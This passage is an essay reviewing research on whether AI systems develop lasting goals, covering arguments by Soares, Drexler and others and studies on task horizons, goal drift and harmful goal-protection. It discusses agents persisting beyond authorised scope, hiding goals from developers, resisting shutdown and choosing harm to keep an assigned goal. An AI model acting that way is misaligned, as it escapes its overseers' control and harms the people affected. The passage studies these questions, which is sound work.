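The third step of the argument requires a system to keep the same target until it finishes the task, but leaves open what happens afterwards. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, focused on this in his reply under Soares's post. A model that proposes good ways of getting X, and adapts them to obstacles, may propose equally good ways of getting Y if someone asks for Y instead. By Soares's definition, it wants X in one conversation and Y in the next, and people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. But arguments that AI is dangerous usually assume that people can't control or test what it wants. Christiano thinks much of the force of Soares's argument comes from switching between these two meanings of "want".

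Replanning doesn't seem to require a standing goal either. A program could ask a model at every step which action would now do most to bring about X. The model would take each new obstacle into account without having X as a goal between questions. One commenter compared this to a corporation, which can pursue a plan for decades even though the employees who carry it out want other things.

Defenders of Soares replied that the whole system matters. A program that repeatedly asks a model how to advance a project, and then carries out the answers, may pursue the project as persistently as a single agent would. They also expect developers to give such systems more freedom to act, because waiting for people to remove obstacles is inefficient. This is a good reply to the claim that a system made of indifferent parts must be harmless, but the goal of such a system is written down where its operators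 can read and change it.

Another commenter distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one. People can pursue different goals for a while without devoting their lives to a single objective, and an assistant might likewise plan only when it has a request to fulfil. A defender answered that a person who helps with a request usually does so for the sake of some other goal, and that an AI able to answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have other goals too. Soares needs this last claim as an additional premise to get from persistence to standing goals. The comparison with people makes it plausible but doesn't establish it, because people had needs of their own before anyone made requests of them.

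A chess program can answer almost any move, but it does nothing if its opponent overturns the board. It persists only against obstacles that it can detect and has some means of dealing with. An agent trained on real software can meet a much wider range of obstacles, including missing permissions and broken tools. The breadth of the training environment may therefore matter as much as the length of the tasks.

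One commenter tried to make the dispute testable by giving a 70% chance that, by December 2025, an AI would write novels that beat a randomly chosen bookshop novel at least half the time in blind comparisons. He expected that it could do this without goals that hold across situations. Others objected that he had defined success precisely but hadn't said how to tell whether the AI was still a tool. Without that definition, even a very good novel wouldn't settle the dispute.

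### Selection for usefulness

Drexler replies that training and evolution select for different things. An animal that fails to keep itself alive passes on nothing, so animals' abilities all evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training keeps network weights that reduce the loss, and engineers keep designs that learn efficiently and products that people find useful. None of these criteria rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler expects the usual result to be "responsive agency", which means applying intelligence to a task when someone assigns one.

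He acknowledges that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour. But he notes that training a system to win a game isn't training it to want to play often, or at all. A model rewarded for fixing software would gain nothing in training from looking for more software to fix once it had finished. This explains better than Soares does why a model's persistence might stop at the end of a task. But it doesn't rule out persistence beyond the task, because a standing goal that produced the same behaviour during training would earn the same reward.

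Drexler also denies that large projects need a single persistent agent. Some systems could draw up alternative plans, people could choose between them, and other systems could carry out limited tasks and report the results. Organisations already work this way. The arrangement could replace much of the persistence in Soares's argument, because people would decide after each setback whether to continue. But those decisions take time, and a company in a hurry might prefer to leave them to the AI. Drexler himself lists economic pressure as one way more autonomous systems could arise.

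*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, makes a related reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. Hendrycks argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich answer that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders have produced many gentle, obedient breeds by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and that people still decide which AI systems to copy, modify and discard.

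Unlike blind selection, engineers can also foresee some of the effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch, and copy good ideas from unrelated systems. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI systems would be likely to evolve selfishness only if they "went feral" and reproduced without human control, which they agree could be extremely dangerous.

They caution that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have also bred fighting dogs and could build AI weapons. Their argument also doesn't directly answer Soares's, because they set aside the idea that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. A sheepdog is domesticated but extremely persistent, and it may try to herd children when there are no sheep. Selection for usefulness can evidently produce a lasting drive if the drive makes the animal better at its work.

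Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI could hide selfish motives if it understood how people select it. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply is effective against the claim that selection gradually builds up selfishness, but an AI could have a reason to hide any standing goal, selfish or not, that its developers would remove.

In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". He says evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and belong to a self that tries to survive, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. Three researchers had objected that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and Boudry replies that breeders did the same for thousands of years. That is true, but it also means that selecting for good behaviour can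 leave the cause of that behaviour undetermined. A reader objected that the distinction between the two kinds of goal may not last, because agents are working on longer and longer tasks.

### How long the tasks have become

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete by its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

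METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 reduced its January values for recent models by up to 20%. In June it published figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust. A model also fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

Even so, the increase makes Soares's claim easier to test than it was in 2023, when he was explaining why models were bad at long tasks and didn't seem to want much. If he is right, models that complete day-long tasks should be much more persistent than GPT-4 was. In 2026, OpenAI (in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*) and Anthropic both described agents that had persisted at a task beyond the scope anyone had authorised. This fits his prediction, but an agent whose goal lasted only as long as its task might do the same.

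### Trying less hard than they could

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by first measuring a model's skill at each part of a task, then working out how well it would do if it used all of that skill. Their score is

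GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skill − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a good strategy was to measure each block several times. Towers built at random average 15 centimetres. If a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17.3 centimetres but its towers average only 16.5, its score is its gain over random towers divided by the gain its skill allows, which is 1.5/2.3, or about 0.65. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

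Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not use their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went on to build a poor tower. The length of the text the model had to process didn't explain the drop.

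The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high in a task where 20% of actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. So they coped well with disturbances while carrying out a plan, even though they may have collected too little information before making one.

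Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They suggest that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. If so, a low score for the assigned goal could partly reflect a general preference for finishing quickly. The models are also old, and training on longer tasks may have raised scores since then.

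Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a series of grid mazes to solve one step at a time. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew and the walls multiplied. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit like "go up and right". The researchers then added keys:

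| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
| No door, key useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The model could pursue an intermediate goal when it had to, but it also tended to move towards keys it didn't need. When there was no door, 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. This resembles the agent that collected too many keys for its chests, but the cause may be different. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, which could have led the model to treat the key as important. Removing that explanation would help to show whether the prompt or the training caused this behaviour.

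### Mistakes that don't add up to a goal

If a model is pursuing the wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues used this idea to divide a model's errors into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors come entirely from random variation. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

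The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was also true when comparing long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so the greater difficulty of questions that take longer doesn't seem to fully explain the trend. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy.

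In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser as it minimised a mathematical function step by step. As the transformers grew, bias fell faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

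Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, however, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if bias² falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and variance from 0.01 to 0.005, incoherence rises from 20% to 33%, although total error falls by 70%. The researchers also believe that the goals in their tasks were specified correctly, so the tasks had little chance of revealing a model that pursued a wrong goal. They warn that consistent errors could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing.

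Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems that optimise a fixed objective are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. But systems that write grammatical English are also extremely rare, and training produces them. Reinforcement learning on long tasks puts considerable effort into pushing models towards optimising an objective, because random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them, and a model that learns to check its own work earns more reward. The paper's results are therefore good evidence about how models failed in 2025, but weaker evidence about what further training will produce.

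### Holding on to an assigned goal

Agents may also drift from a goal gradually. *Technical Report* (2025) studied this "goal drift" in agents that faced competing goals over more than 100,000 tokens of text. All of them drifted to some extent, and they drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to change course. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reported that recent agents kept to the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits even under such pressure. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. Recent agents were therefore better at keeping to an assigned goal, but what they took the goal to be still depended on the text in their context.

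Whether a model protects an assigned goal also depends on which goal it is. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choose between losing a goal and doing something harmful to keep it. They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used its answers to place the goals on one scale and the harms on another. A simple sum based on the two scales explained over half of the variation in choices held back for testing.

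The two scales matched 99% of the model's comparisons between goals and 98% of those between harms. This consistent ranking presumably came from training, since the prompts assigned the goals without specifying how much each mattered. The model therefore had something like standing preferences, although ranking outcomes when asked is different from trying to bring them about.

Jaipersaud and Creager also show why a low rate of harmful actions can be misleading:

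P(harmful action) = P(reaching a decision) × P(choosing harm, given a decision)

A 5% rate of harmful actions could mean that the model reaches a decision in every run and nearly always refuses, or that it reaches one in only 10% of runs and chooses harm in half of those. In the simulated agent tasks, the rates were low mostly because the model never reached a decision in many runs. A more persistent model might reach one more often, and its rate of harmful actions could then rise without any change in its preferences.

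Another way to look for standing goals is to let a model choose its own. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did this with five models in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. People explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most of the models found one solution and kept using it, or did surprisingly badly. Copies of the same model behaved very similarly. That might reflect a shared standing preference, but a habit of repeating whatever works could produce the same behaviour.

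### What would reveal a lasting goal

A transformer can't simply carry a goal forward from token to token as it writes, because each time it passes information to a later token it uses up one of its limited number of layers. That may be why the coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied seemed to keep returning to its written instructions. They propose that the model compares the instructions with the code so far to work out what remains. When they intervened halfway through a piece of code to change what certain attention heads read from the instructions, the model switched to a different subtask.

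This fits the view that a model gets its goals from the prompt, but it doesn't rule out lasting goals. Every conversation uses the same weights, so a tendency stored in them could recreate the same goal each time. An agent that keeps notes could also pass a goal on to its later sessions.

An agent could resist shutdown in the middle of a task whether its goal is lasting or temporary, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing. Resistance after the task is complete, or after the user has cancelled it, would be better evidence of a lasting goal. So would continued effort towards an old goal after someone has replaced it, since an agent with only task-bound goals should pursue the new goal as skilfully as it pursued the old one.

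*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) proposes that an AI with persistent goals should keep its declared objectives across topics and sessions until it completes them or someone revises them. An obedient assistant with a good memory could pass this test, so evidence that an AI has a goal of its own would have to show it pursuing an outcome that nobody requested. Suppose an agent books travel, repairs software and edits letters, and in all three jobs obtains more computing power than it needs. If it keeps doing so when this makes its assigned work worse, and finds another way when the usual one is blocked, a lasting goal becomes a more likely explanation. Experimenters would also have to erase its notes and vary the role it is playing, in case it is only continuing an earlier plan or imitating a character.

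Developers could test whether training on long tasks makes models goal-directed by training two copies of the same model, one on many short tasks and the other on fewer long ones, and comparing them on the same tests. Everitt, Hägele and their colleagues mostly compared already trained models that differed in many other ways, so they can't isolate the effect of the length of training tasks.
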